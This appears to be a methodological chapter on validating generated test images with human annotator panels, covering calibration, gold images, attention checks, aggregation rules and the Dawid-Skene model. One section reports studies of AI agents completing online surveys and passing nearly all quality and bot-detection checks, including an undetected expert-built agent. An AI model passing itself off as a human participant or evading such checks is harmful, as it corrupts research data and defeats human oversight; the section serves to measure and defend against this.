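The training sessions for the power-line images were a form of calibration, in which annotators learn to apply criteria in the same way. Calibration starts with a codebook, a document that defines each answer, gives examples and settles borderline cases. The annotators use it to judge practice images that are not part of the test, working independently, then compare their answers and discuss where they differed. The tester revises the codebook based on that discussion. The annotators then independently judge a fresh set of practice images to measure whether agreement has improved.

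Suppose the three annotators practise on 40 street images under the rule that a pedestrian is "anyone on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle". They disagree about a life-size figure on a bus-stop advertisement, a pair of legs behind a parked van and a man on a bench. Everyone can see the advertisement and the man on the bench, but the rule doesn't cover them. One annotator overlooked the legs. The tester adds rulings on printed figures and seated people, following the labels used to train the classifier, and reminds everyone to look behind parked vehicles.

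The next 40 images need to contain new advertisements and new benches. If the annotators judged the old images again, they would remember what the group had decided, and their agreement would rise even if the new rulings were useless. If they still disagree on the new images, the wording may be unclear or the pictures may be ambiguous, and more discussion helps only if the problem is the wording.

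The study by Sun and colleagues illustrates why the fresh round matters. To classify the reasons for the crowd's mistakes, two of the researchers separately read the mistakes from one library and then agreed on 12 categories. When they applied these categories to mistakes from the other two libraries, they still often disagreed, with kappa values of only 0.26 and 0.49.

Reporting agreement from before the final discussion is also important. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers sorted written survey answers by theme. Each drew up a codebook, they merged the two, and both then sorted all the answers again independently. Their agreement was 0.65 on a measure that allows several themes per answer. They then resolved the remaining conflicts, which necessarily brought agreement to 100%. Only the 0.65 indicates how reliably they applied the codebook, and even that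 may be too high because they had read the same answers while writing the codebook.

For *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated 300 generated images for how well they matched their prompts and how far they could serve a harmful purpose. The annotators first rated ten practice images from outside the test set. The researchers used these to clear up ambiguities in the instructions, then kept the wording unchanged so that early and late images would be judged by the same rules. There was no second practice round, so it is unclear whether the discussion improved agreement. The effect of training is also unclear in the power-line study, because its only kappa was measured afterwards.

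The pedestrian codebook should define terms, for example by ruling that printed figures don't count as pedestrians, but leave annotators to judge doubtful shapes. Calibration would go too far if it also required them to count a grey upright blur beside a crossing, which they may not see as a pedestrian. They would agree more, but their verdicts would no longer be evidence of what people recognise.

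### Independent answers and hidden origins

After calibration, the annotators should not discuss images until they have all recorded their answers. Three votes for "pedestrian" are stronger evidence than one because each annotator could have answered differently. If two of them saw the first vote and went along with it, the 3-0 result is one person's opinion counted three times. Measures of agreement would then mostly show how willing people are to follow a colleague.

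The annotators can still discuss their votes afterwards, as long as the tester keeps the original votes. Sun and colleagues concluded that experts are much more useful when they can discuss disagreements than when they only vote. Their comparison can't show this, because they defined the answers after discussion as correct. But they noted that typical disagreements came from oversights or from confusion about the definition, and a short conversation can fix both.

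Zhu and colleagues hid from each annotator the other annotators' ratings, the software scores and the name of the generator that had produced each image. Hiding the generator matters most when annotators have a stake in the comparison, because someone who knows that an image comes from the team's new method may unintentionally rate it more generously. Removing the name from the screen may not be enough, since a file name, a watermark or a long run of images in one style can reveal the generator. Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the images separately for each annotator, which breaks up such runs and keeps everyone from reaching the same images when they are tired.

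A similar conflict of interest can arise when annotators have a stake in the system under test. The experts who checked the power-line images worked for the company whose product the images would test, and each image they rejected removed a chance for that product to fail. Nothing suggests they were too strict, but a buyer who relies on such a test would have reason to ask for an outside specialist to check at least a sample of the images.

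### Approval records and attention checks

A tester who recruits strangers needs some way to tell whether they are doing the work. The cheapest is an approval-rate filter, which admits only people whose earlier clients accepted nearly all of their submissions. The filter can exclude people whose work many clients have rejected, but a high approval rate doesn't prove that the earlier work was correct, since clients who never check the answers usually accept them.

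A worker's approval record may not belong to the person answering. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social media posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They found closely related internet addresses among 41% of the participants on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. The related addresses may mean that some participants were working together.

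An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* gives the example of an instruction to select "strongly agree". It also describes questions that take a moment's thought, such as asking who was weak if a man couldn't lift his son "because he was so weak". Failing such a check suggests that the person wasn't reading. Too many trick questions will exclude honest people who slipped once and may make participants think harder than they otherwise would, which matters if the tester wants first impressions.

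Software can detect other signs of carelessness while people work. Sun and colleagues warned anyone who tried to submit a task in under a minute, and alerted people who gave contradictory answers. In the pedestrian task, an annotator who ticks both "A pedestrian" and "A street with nobody in it" has made a mistake, and the program can display a correction prompt immediately. Neither check would detect an annotator who carefully applies the wrong definition.

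### Easy and hard gold images

Gold images have a known correct answer, so the tester can use them to measure how accurately annotators judge. The tester mixes them in with the other images so that annotators can't give them special care.

Checks during the task can matter a lot. When Sun and colleagues first ran their study with only a qualification test, accuracy was 42 to 52%, far worse than answering "false" every time. After they added gold questions, speed warnings, contradiction checks and other measures, accuracy rose above 93%. Because so many rules were false, a better sign of improvement is how often the crowd was right when it called a rule true, which rose from under 14% to at least 67%. They made the changes together and recruited new people, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gold questions alone.

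Their gold questions were also easy to pass. Only people who had rushed an earlier task received them, and they repeated qualification questions that the person had already answered correctly. A wrong answer therefore meant that the person had stopped paying attention, but someone who had misunderstood part of the task could pass every time.

Many of the crowd's remaining errors were misunderstandings. Sun and colleagues examined 582 wrong answers and attributed 22% to confusion about what made a rule true and another 22% to misreading how the code worked. In a further 18%, people gave a correct explanation but selected the wrong answer, possibly because they were asked whether they agreed with the automated tool, not whether the rule was true. More than a third were nonsense or too unclear to classify.

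Gold images for the pedestrian task have the same weakness if they show only a person in full daylight or an empty road, because everyone who looks will pass, including someone who thinks cyclists count as pedestrians. The gold set needs images near the boundary, such as a person pushing a bicycle, a cyclist waiting with one foot on the ground, a shop-window mannequin, a pedestrian half hidden by a van, and a lamppost in fog that could pass for a person. An annotator who gets the easy images right but consistently accepts cyclists has misunderstood the rule and needs an explanation. An annotator who makes errors on easy and hard images alike is probably not looking at them.

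It can be hard to establish the correct answer for a difficult gold image. Sometimes the tester can build the answer in, for example by adding fog to a photograph of an empty street, so that any reported pedestrian must be a mistake. A wholly artificial image has no original scene to check, so the tester needs several careful people to judge it independently and should use it as gold only if they agree. If they disagree, the image is ambiguous, and marking an annotator down for either answer would be unfair. It would also gradually fill the panel with people who interpret ambiguous images the way the tester does.

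Gold images should also resemble the test images, because a few crisp photographs among 200 generated scenes are easy to spot. Their answers need to be reasonably balanced too. An annotator who ticks "A pedestrian" every time scores 90% if 18 of 20 gold images show a pedestrian, but only 50% if ten do. Reporting the two kinds of error separately is better still, because mistaking a lamppost for a pedestrian leads to false acceptances, while overlooking a half-hidden pedestrian leads to false dismissals.

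### AI-generated answers in paid studies

All of these checks assume a person is answering. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed the older safeguards to catch inattentive or confused people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that uses a language model to complete surveys by itself. Across 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the quality checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

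That result shows what an agent can do, but not how many are taking part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that people have confused several things. A human participant may ask a chatbot for help with an answer. Someone may also give an agent a link and have it complete one survey. It is much harder for an agent to keep an account on a managed platform for months without detection, and Rothschild and colleagues say nobody has shown this. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is still useful for reading the evidence.

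Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for detecting AI on 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests turned out to be useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. A researcher who had used those tests online would have mistaken many humans for machines. The team kept the five that worked best and counted everyone who failed at least one of them:

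| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted an answer, and some agents may have passed undetected. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that was never caught, but running it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so anyone using it for the pay would lose money at those prices.

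In other studies, Mechanical Turk came last by an even wider margin. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI, who made up 8% of the sample on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, reports that automated checks flagged 11 to 16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk as not human and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of agents that use a language model. Much of the difference between 84% and 16% probably arises because Xu and Malkin also counted people who got help from a chatbot.

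The preprint also concluded that differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more than AI. Platforms with their own participant panels did better than marketplaces that bring in participants from elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study and supplied the detection tool, and that Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it. However, Zhang and colleagues found Prolific's failure rate statistically indistinguishable from that of people tested in person, which makes Prolific's low figure in the preprint more credible.

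### What this means for judging images

These studies concern surveys, many with written answers, not image labeling. Someone who labels street scenes only has to click, so they have less reason to ask a chatbot for help, and careless clicking may well be the greater danger. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest themselves, a kind of carelessness that gold images would still catch.

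An agent that judges the images itself would be harder to notice. Current models accept pictures as well as text, so a correct answer on an obvious gold image would no longer show that a person is answering. Speed checks may not help either, since the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other participants. A click-only task also produces none of the typing data that Zhang and colleagues found most effective for detecting AI. A tester could collect some typing data by asking for a short written reason on a few images, as Zhu and colleagues did for every rating.

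An AI agent answering in place of a person could do more damage here than in an opinion survey, because the panel is meant to establish what people see and the agent would supply the output of another vision system instead. If that system makes some of the same mistakes as the classifier, the panel could dismiss failures that a human would have recognised.

Asking people not to use AI is still worthwhile. In Xu and Malkin's survey, none of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request showed signs of AI use, compared with 8% of those who didn't receive it. The difference is only about four people, so the evidence is weak. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked poorly, as 29% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

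### Recruiting a panel now

Many of the experiments described so far relied on Mechanical Turk, and nobody can repeat them there. Amazon stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, and TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gives 30 September 2026 as the date of the platform's permanent closure. Kauffman, who worked on the platform, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 people had signed up and that the pay was typically poor. A tester comparing new results with Riccio and Tonella's acceptance rates, for instance, will have to use a different population of annotators.

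The remaining platforms compete partly on how well they know their participants. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, software that looks for non-human behaviour throughout a study. Rothschild and colleagues add that such platforms can track an account's behaviour and devices over time, which researchers can't do with a single survey. These claims come largely from the platforms themselves or people connected with them. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for continued independent checks, and for researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

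An identity check shows who holds the account, but that person could still have a chatbot do the judging. Supervision is a stronger safeguard when the judgments will support a safety claim. The annotators can work in a room with the tester, or in a managed team whose members the tester has met, on computers that run only the labelling program. This costs more per hour and limits the tester to a smaller, less varied group, and colleagues from one office may share habits that affect their judgments.

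A supervised panel is practical for 200 images. One annotator would need less than half an hour at the six or seven seconds per image that Kang and colleagues recorded. Even if the judging took twice as long, it would fit into a morning with the calibration and gold images. The three annotators could be members of the public with normal eyesight and no connection to the developer. They would practise together, then judge the images at separate screens.

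The tester should decide beforehand what score on the gold images disqualifies an annotator, and should check the scores before looking at any votes on the candidate failures. Otherwise the tester would be tempted to find fault with whoever kept voting "anything else". If an annotator is disqualified, a newly trained one has to judge all 200 images, because keeping some of the old answers would mean that different images had different panels.

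## Turning several answers into one verdict

Three annotators judged the 200 street images. They all agreed on 152 and split two to one on the other 48. The verdicts on those 48 depend on the aggregation rule, and changing the rule can move the share of genuine failures from 70% to 92% with the same votes.

### The rules applied to the pedestrian images

Majority rule accepts an image if more than half of the annotators saw the intended class. A two-thirds rule is stricter only on some panel sizes. Both rules require two votes on a panel of three, but on a panel of five, majority rule requires three votes and the two-thirds rule requires four. Unanimity accepts an image only if every annotator saw the intended class. A tester can also discard every image on which the annotators split and calculate the result from the rest.

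| Rule | Accepted | Dismissed | Left out | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 170 | 30 | 0 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Unanimity | 140 | 60 | 0 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Discard if split | 140 | 12 | 48 | 140 of 152 (92%) |

Unanimity and discarding accept the same 140 images. The percentages differ because unanimity counts the 48 split images as dismissed, while discarding removes them from the total.

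Other methods use more than the number of votes. In adjudication, the annotators discuss the images they disagreed on, or an expert decides. Weighted voting gives more influence to annotators who make fewer mistakes. A tester can also keep the full distribution of answers for each image and report it alongside the verdict or in place of it.

When annotators choose from a list of classes, there may be no majority. Five people might give two votes to "5", two to "6" and one to "not a digit". The tester must then use the most common answer, if there is one, or call the image undecided. With a panel of three, grouping the answers into two categories, such as "pedestrian" and "anything else", avoids this problem.

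Published studies don't always make the rule for combining answers clear. Merabishvili and colleagues used two annotators and counted an image as valid if "the annotator" answered yes, so it is unclear how they handled disagreements. With 25 images per setting, the decision on each disputed image would change the acceptance rate by four percentage points.

### Error rates when annotators err independently

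Suppose each annotator gives the wrong answer on 10% of images, whether or not the image shows a pedestrian, and one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A majority is wrong if exactly two of the three annotators err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. With $e = 0.1$, the probability is

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.$$

Majority rule therefore accepts 2.8% of the images that have no pedestrian and dismisses 2.8% of those that do.

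Unanimity accepts a bad image only if all three people err, which has a probability of $e^3$, or 0.1%. But it dismisses a genuine failure as soon as one person errs, and that happens with probability

$$1-(1-e)^3 = 0.271.$$

If 160 of the 200 candidate failures were genuine, unanimity would dismiss about 43 of them, while majority rule would dismiss four or five. Under unanimity, the false dismissal rate rises as annotators are added, reaching 41% with five people.

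Discarding images with split votes gives an error rate of only 0.1% in each direction, but it removes 27% of the images. In practice, the discarded images aren't a random sample, because people disagree more about some pictures than others.

### Two designs from 2018

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used a generative model to make pictures from scratch that would fool a classifier. Five people on Mechanical Turk labeled each picture, and the majority answer was used. Annotators could click "N/A" if a picture did not look legitimate or belonged to no class.

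The researchers first tried the procedure on real handwritten digits, where 99.6% of the majority answers were correct. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each digit for each of two classifiers with mathematical guarantees. According to the majority, 86.6% and 88.8% of the pictures showed the intended digit. For pictures meant to show a "1", the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%.

The check on real digits is weak evidence of the panel's reliability on the generated pictures, which were much harder to label. All five annotators agreed on only about 40 to 55% of the generated pictures, depending on the data set. For faces, the majority confirmed the intended class on 91.1% or 86.7% of the pictures, depending on the version of the method, but all five agreed on only about 55%. Requiring unanimity would have reduced the headline result from about 90% to little more than 50%.

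*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders that required human judges to be unanimous. Defenders would submit classifiers that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers could send them any picture. An attack would succeed only if every human judge called the picture an unambiguous bird or bicycle and the classifier confidently gave the other label. One success would break a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win the main prize.

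Attackers in such a contest have good reason to submit ambiguous pictures and hope that the judges make mistakes. If each judge errs independently on 10% of images, a three-person majority has a 94% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of 100 bad pictures. Requiring all three judges to accept a picture lowers that chance to about 10%. Wrongly rejecting a valid picture matters less, because the attacker can submit a clearer one the next day.

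Brown and colleagues planned further protection against both errors. Defenders could appeal if they disagreed with the judges about a picture, and the organisers would re-examine every failed attack before awarding the main prize.

Song and colleagues wanted to estimate a rate, and majority rule suits that better than unanimity does. If 180 of 200 candidate failures are genuine and each annotator independently misjudges 10% of images, majority rule accepts about 175 candidates and unanimity only about 131. That loss is acceptable if a tester only wants to prove that a classifier fails at least once, but it makes an estimate of the number of genuine failures too low.

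### When annotators make the same mistakes

The calculations so far depend on annotators making mistakes independently, which is rarely realistic for generated images. If fog makes a lamppost look like a person, it will probably mislead all three annotators, even if they work in separate rooms.

To allow for this, let $P$ be the probability that an annotator errs on a particular image, and let it vary from image to image. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for the error rate of a three-person majority, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all images:

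$$\mathbb{E}[3P^2 - 2P^3].$$

Suppose 5% of the images without a pedestrian are so misleading that each annotator errs with probability 0.9. To keep the average error at 10%, the probability on the remaining images must be about 0.058. The majority is wrong on 97.2% of the misleading images and 1.0% of the others, so

$$0.05 \times 0.972 + 0.95 \times 0.0097 \approx 0.058.$$

False acceptances under majority rule rise from 2.8% to 5.8%, although every annotator is as accurate as before. Under unanimity they rise from 0.1% to 3.7%, because all three annotators err on 72.9% of the misleading images.

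Genuine failures can have the same pattern, for example if 5% of them show a pedestrian so well hidden that nine in ten people miss it. The full comparison is then:

| Rule | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance, shared errors | False dismissal, independent errors | False dismissal, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 20.6% |

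Unanimity dismisses fewer genuine failures when annotators share errors, because more of their mistakes fall on the same images. Its rate of false acceptances is still lower than majority rule's, but the difference shrinks from 28-fold to less than twofold.

Extra annotators hardly help with misleading images. When errors are independent, going from three annotators to five cuts false acceptances under majority rule from 2.8% to 0.9%, but in the example with shared errors they fall only from 5.8% to 5.1%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which is 5% in this example.

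*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent voters a panel is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma},$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators and $\gamma$ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 0.37, so three annotators are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even an enormous panel would be worth only 2.7.

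Some direct evidence suggests that people make the same errors. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), annotators marked objects in overhead images. Some worked independently and had their marks combined by majority, while in other groups one person marked the objects and others reviewed the marks. The independent groups marked fewer things that weren't there but missed real objects just as often as the other groups, probably because everyone overlooked the same ones, which were in shadow, had low contrast or stood close to something similar. A panel judging distant pedestrians at dusk could fail in the same way.

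Some items are harder than others, which is enough to correlate annotators' errors even if they never confer. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) describes this correlation as small and reports that methods that ignored it were still useful. That is plausible for ordinary crowd tasks, but test generators search for pictures near the border between classes, which should produce more misleading images than a random sample of photographs would.

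Panels of AI models can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures don't apply to people judging images, but they show that a majority can do worse than its best member.

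### What happens to the split images

The study of three kinds of generative model by Maryam and colleagues shows how much the treatment of splits can affect a published result. The researchers built 15 generators, one of each kind for each of five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of animals and vehicles, teddy bears, and pizzas. They gave each generator 100 starting points, discarded those the classifier already got wrong, and ran the search with smaller and larger initial alterations.

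On Mechanical Turk, 364 people with approval rates above 95% answered 182 surveys, and all of them passed one easy attention check. Each cell below lists candidate failures, valid images, and valid images that kept their label, in that order.

| Task | Alterations | Variational autoencoder | Generative adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Smaller | 4 / 2 / 2 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 44 / 20 / 6 |
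| | Larger | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | Smaller | 33 / 17 / 7 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 66 / 26 / 15 |
| | Larger | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | Smaller | 32 / 17 / 5 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 78 / 47 / 29 |
| | Larger | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | Smaller | 14 / 11 / 9 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 86 / 79 / 39 |
| | Larger | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
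| Pizzas | Smaller | 25 / 23 / 21 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 71 / 70 / 65 |
| | Larger | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Diffusion models found the most genuine failures on all three photograph tasks. On digits and house numbers, generative adversarial networks did best with the larger alterations. In total, 634 of 1,819 candidate failures (35%) were valid and kept their label. The share was 41% for diffusion models, 33% for variational autoencoders and 29% for generative adversarial networks.

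The autoencoders' counts on photographs are low partly because the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 initial teddy bear images, which limited them to 14 failures at most. Nine of those 14 kept their label with the larger alterations, a higher share than the diffusion model's 46 of 87. A tester who wants many failures would choose the diffusion model, but one who has to pay people to check every image might not.

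For animals and vehicles with the larger alterations, diffusion models produced 37 label-preserving images and generative adversarial networks produced 5, a ratio of about seven to one. The paper's text gives the ratio as up to 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

Maryam and colleagues wrote that they excluded images on which the two annotators disagreed about validity, but their percentages still count these images in the total. For the autoencoder's handwritten digits with the larger alterations, the published validity rate is 73.74%, which is 73 divided by all 99 candidate failures. The other validity rates are calculated the same way. A disagreement therefore lowers the generator's validity rate, as it does under a unanimity rule.

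Riccio and Tonella also removed split images from the total. Their annotators agreed that 52 of DeepXplore's 100 house-number images were valid and 16 were invalid, and disagreed on the other 32. The published validity rate of 77% is 52 out of the 68 images they agreed on. The method of Maryam and colleagues would give 52%.

Comparing the two studies' validity rates directly is misleading. On images of house numbers, SINVAD, which uses a variational autoencoder, has a rate of 90% in the older study, whereas the autoencoder in the newer study has 39% with the larger alterations. With split images kept in both totals, SINVAD's rate is 67%, so nearly half of the gap comes from the calculation. The rest could have many causes, since the studies used different search methods and classifiers.

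Neither method shows how many of the split images were valid. If the unanimous answers for DeepXplore were correct, the true rate could range from 52% (if none of the 32 split images were valid) to 84% (if all were). A tester who publishes 77% is assuming that the split images were valid as often as the others. That is unlikely, because annotators tend to split on images that are hard to recognise. For the pedestrian images, the range is 70% to 94%, and discarding the split images gives 92%, which is close to the top.

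### Adjudication

A tester can narrow this range by having someone look again at the images that split the raters. The best evidence on what this adds to a majority vote comes from medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade diabetic damage in 1,813 photographs of the retina, on a five-step scale from none to the most severe. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus.

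The discussions changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 210 photographs that the consensus graded as moderate or worse, the majority had missed 25, or 11.9%. In 22 of these, the majority had seen no disease. The specialists discussed only photographs they disagreed on, so at least one of them must have been outvoted in each of the 25 cases.

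The comparison favours adjudication because the consensus served as the correct answer. The same people cast the votes and held the discussion, and a persuasive colleague could have talked the others into a mistake. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions grade the photographs. The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 16.2% of the cases that the specialists judged moderate or worse. The two groups differed, but this doesn't prove that the specialists were right each time.

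A specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the majority had missed tiny swellings in blood vessels, and in 20% the problem was telling a real lesion from an artifact. Dust and lens flaws look the same in many photographs, so they can mislead people repeatedly. Image generators also leave recurring marks, and a panel that mistakes one for a pedestrian may make the same error on dozens of images.

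The choice of rule also affected how much a computer model appeared to improve. When the researchers gave a model sharper photographs, its score for detecting at least mild disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (1 would be perfect) when measured against the consensus, but only slightly when measured against the majority grades.

Krause and colleagues found that discussion took considerable time but made the definitions more precise. The tester then has to apply the more precise definitions to the other images too, which is easy to overlook. If the annotators decide during adjudication that a reflection in a shop window doesn't count as a pedestrian, that decision also applies to images with three votes for "pedestrian".

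The adjudicator should judge each image before seeing the votes. In the study of aerial images, the groups with reviewers produced more false marks than the independent groups, perhaps because reviewers hesitated to remove what a colleague had drawn. An adjudicator who reads "2-1 for pedestrian" before seeing the image may be just as reluctant to overrule the panel.

Adjudicating only the images that annotators disagree on misses the errors they share. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of test inputs for ordinary programs, describes a better way to choose which cases to review again. Two reviewers agreed that 275 of 300 inputs were invalid and that 18 were valid, and they disagreed on seven. The researchers reported the three groups separately. Their follow-up covered every disagreement, every input that both reviewers had called valid,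 and some other cases of agreement as a check.

For the pedestrian images, the adjudicator could see all 48 split images and perhaps 30 of the 152 unanimous ones in random order, without knowing which were which. If the adjudicator overturns several unanimous verdicts, the tester has to review the remaining unanimous images too.

### Weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority rule treats every annotator as equally good, a weakness discussed in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014). If the tester knows that an annotator errs on a share $e$ of images, in both directions and independently of the others, the best weight for that person's vote is

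$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

An annotator who errs on 10% of images gets a weight of 2.20, and one who errs on 30% gets 0.85. Two of the weaker annotators have a combined weight of 1.69, so the better one can outvote them.

The tester could measure these error rates with gold images. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. Their model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. It treats the true class of every image as unknown and estimates the classes and the matrices together.

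How often annotators agree is evidence of how accurate they are. Two people who never err never disagree, while someone who guesses between two answers disagrees with a good annotator about half the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that three annotators are enough for two classes if each one's answers carry some information about the truth and their errors are independent given the true class. The tester must also assume that the annotators are right more often than wrong, because otherwise the model would fit the votes equally well with the two classes swapped.

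The usual method of estimation is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The tester can begin by treating the majority verdicts as correct and calculating each annotator's confusion matrix from them. The expectation step then uses the matrices to calculate a probability for each possible class of each image. As set out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), and with the notation slightly changed, the probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$ satisfies

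$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{k,z_{im}}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of images in class $k$, $z_{im}$ is the answer of annotator $m$, and $\theta^{(m)}_{kj}$ is the probability that annotator $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. The maximisation step recalculates the matrices from these probabilities:

$$\theta^{(m)}_{kj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}.$$

It also sets $\pi_k$ to the average of $p_i(k)$ over all images. The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

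For a small example, suppose that 80% of the images contain a pedestrian and that the program has arrived at these estimates:

| Annotator | Answers "pedestrian" when there is one | Answers "pedestrian" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 60% |
| Carla | 95% | 5% |

Anna and Ben vote "pedestrian" on an image and Carla doesn't. The two possibilities have the weights

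$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pedestrian:}\quad & 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0361,\\
\text{no pedestrian:}\quad & 0.2 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.0684.
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of a pedestrian is therefore 0.0361 / 0.1045, or 35%, and the model rejects an image that the majority would accept. If Ben disagrees instead, the probability is 94%. Both images have a 2-1 vote, but Carla's answer counts for much more because she rarely reports pedestrians that aren't there.

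The running example doesn't record who cast which vote, but the model still applies if the three annotators are equally good. There are then three unknowns: the share of images with a pedestrian, the chance of recognising one that is there, and the chance of seeing one that isn't. The values that reproduce the vote counts are 81%, 95% and 32%. They give the following probabilities:

| Votes for "pedestrian" | Images | Probability of a pedestrian | Expected genuine failures |
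|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 99% | 138.8 |
| 2 | 30 | 74% | 22.1 |
| 1 | 18 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.0 |

The model's estimate is about 162 genuine failures, which is more than are accepted under unanimity and fewer than under majority rule. It also implies that majority rule produces about nine false acceptances and one false dismissal, while unanimity produces one false acceptance and 23 false dismissals. About half of the 48 split images would be genuine failures, whereas discarding them amounts to assuming that 92% are.

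These estimates are reliable only if the annotators make their errors independently. Suppose ten of the 140 unanimous images show a lamppost in fog that all three annotators took for a person. The vote counts stay the same, so the model still assigns each unanimous label a 99% probability of being correct and predicts only one mistake among the 140. The tester could not detect the problem from the model's fit, because three unknowns are enough to match these counts exactly.

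The model can overrate annotators who make the same mistakes, because it assumes that they err independently and so treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. This biases the results. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives the example of junior experts who make similar errors because they all took advice from the same senior colleague. If Anna and Ben had learned together to count every upright shape as a pedestrian, the program might have rated them as reliable and Carla as careless. The shared practice sessions that make a panel consistent can therefore also make this model less trustworthy.

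Some extensions reduce the problem. GLAD, also described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gives each image its own difficulty. The probability that annotator $m$ labels image $i$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}},$$

where a higher $\alpha_m$ means a better annotator and a higher $\beta_i$ an easier image. This deals well with blurry images, for which $\beta_i$ is near zero and everyone is guessing. A picture that misleads most people would need a negative $\beta_i$, but the votes on it look exactly like the votes on an easy picture of the other class.

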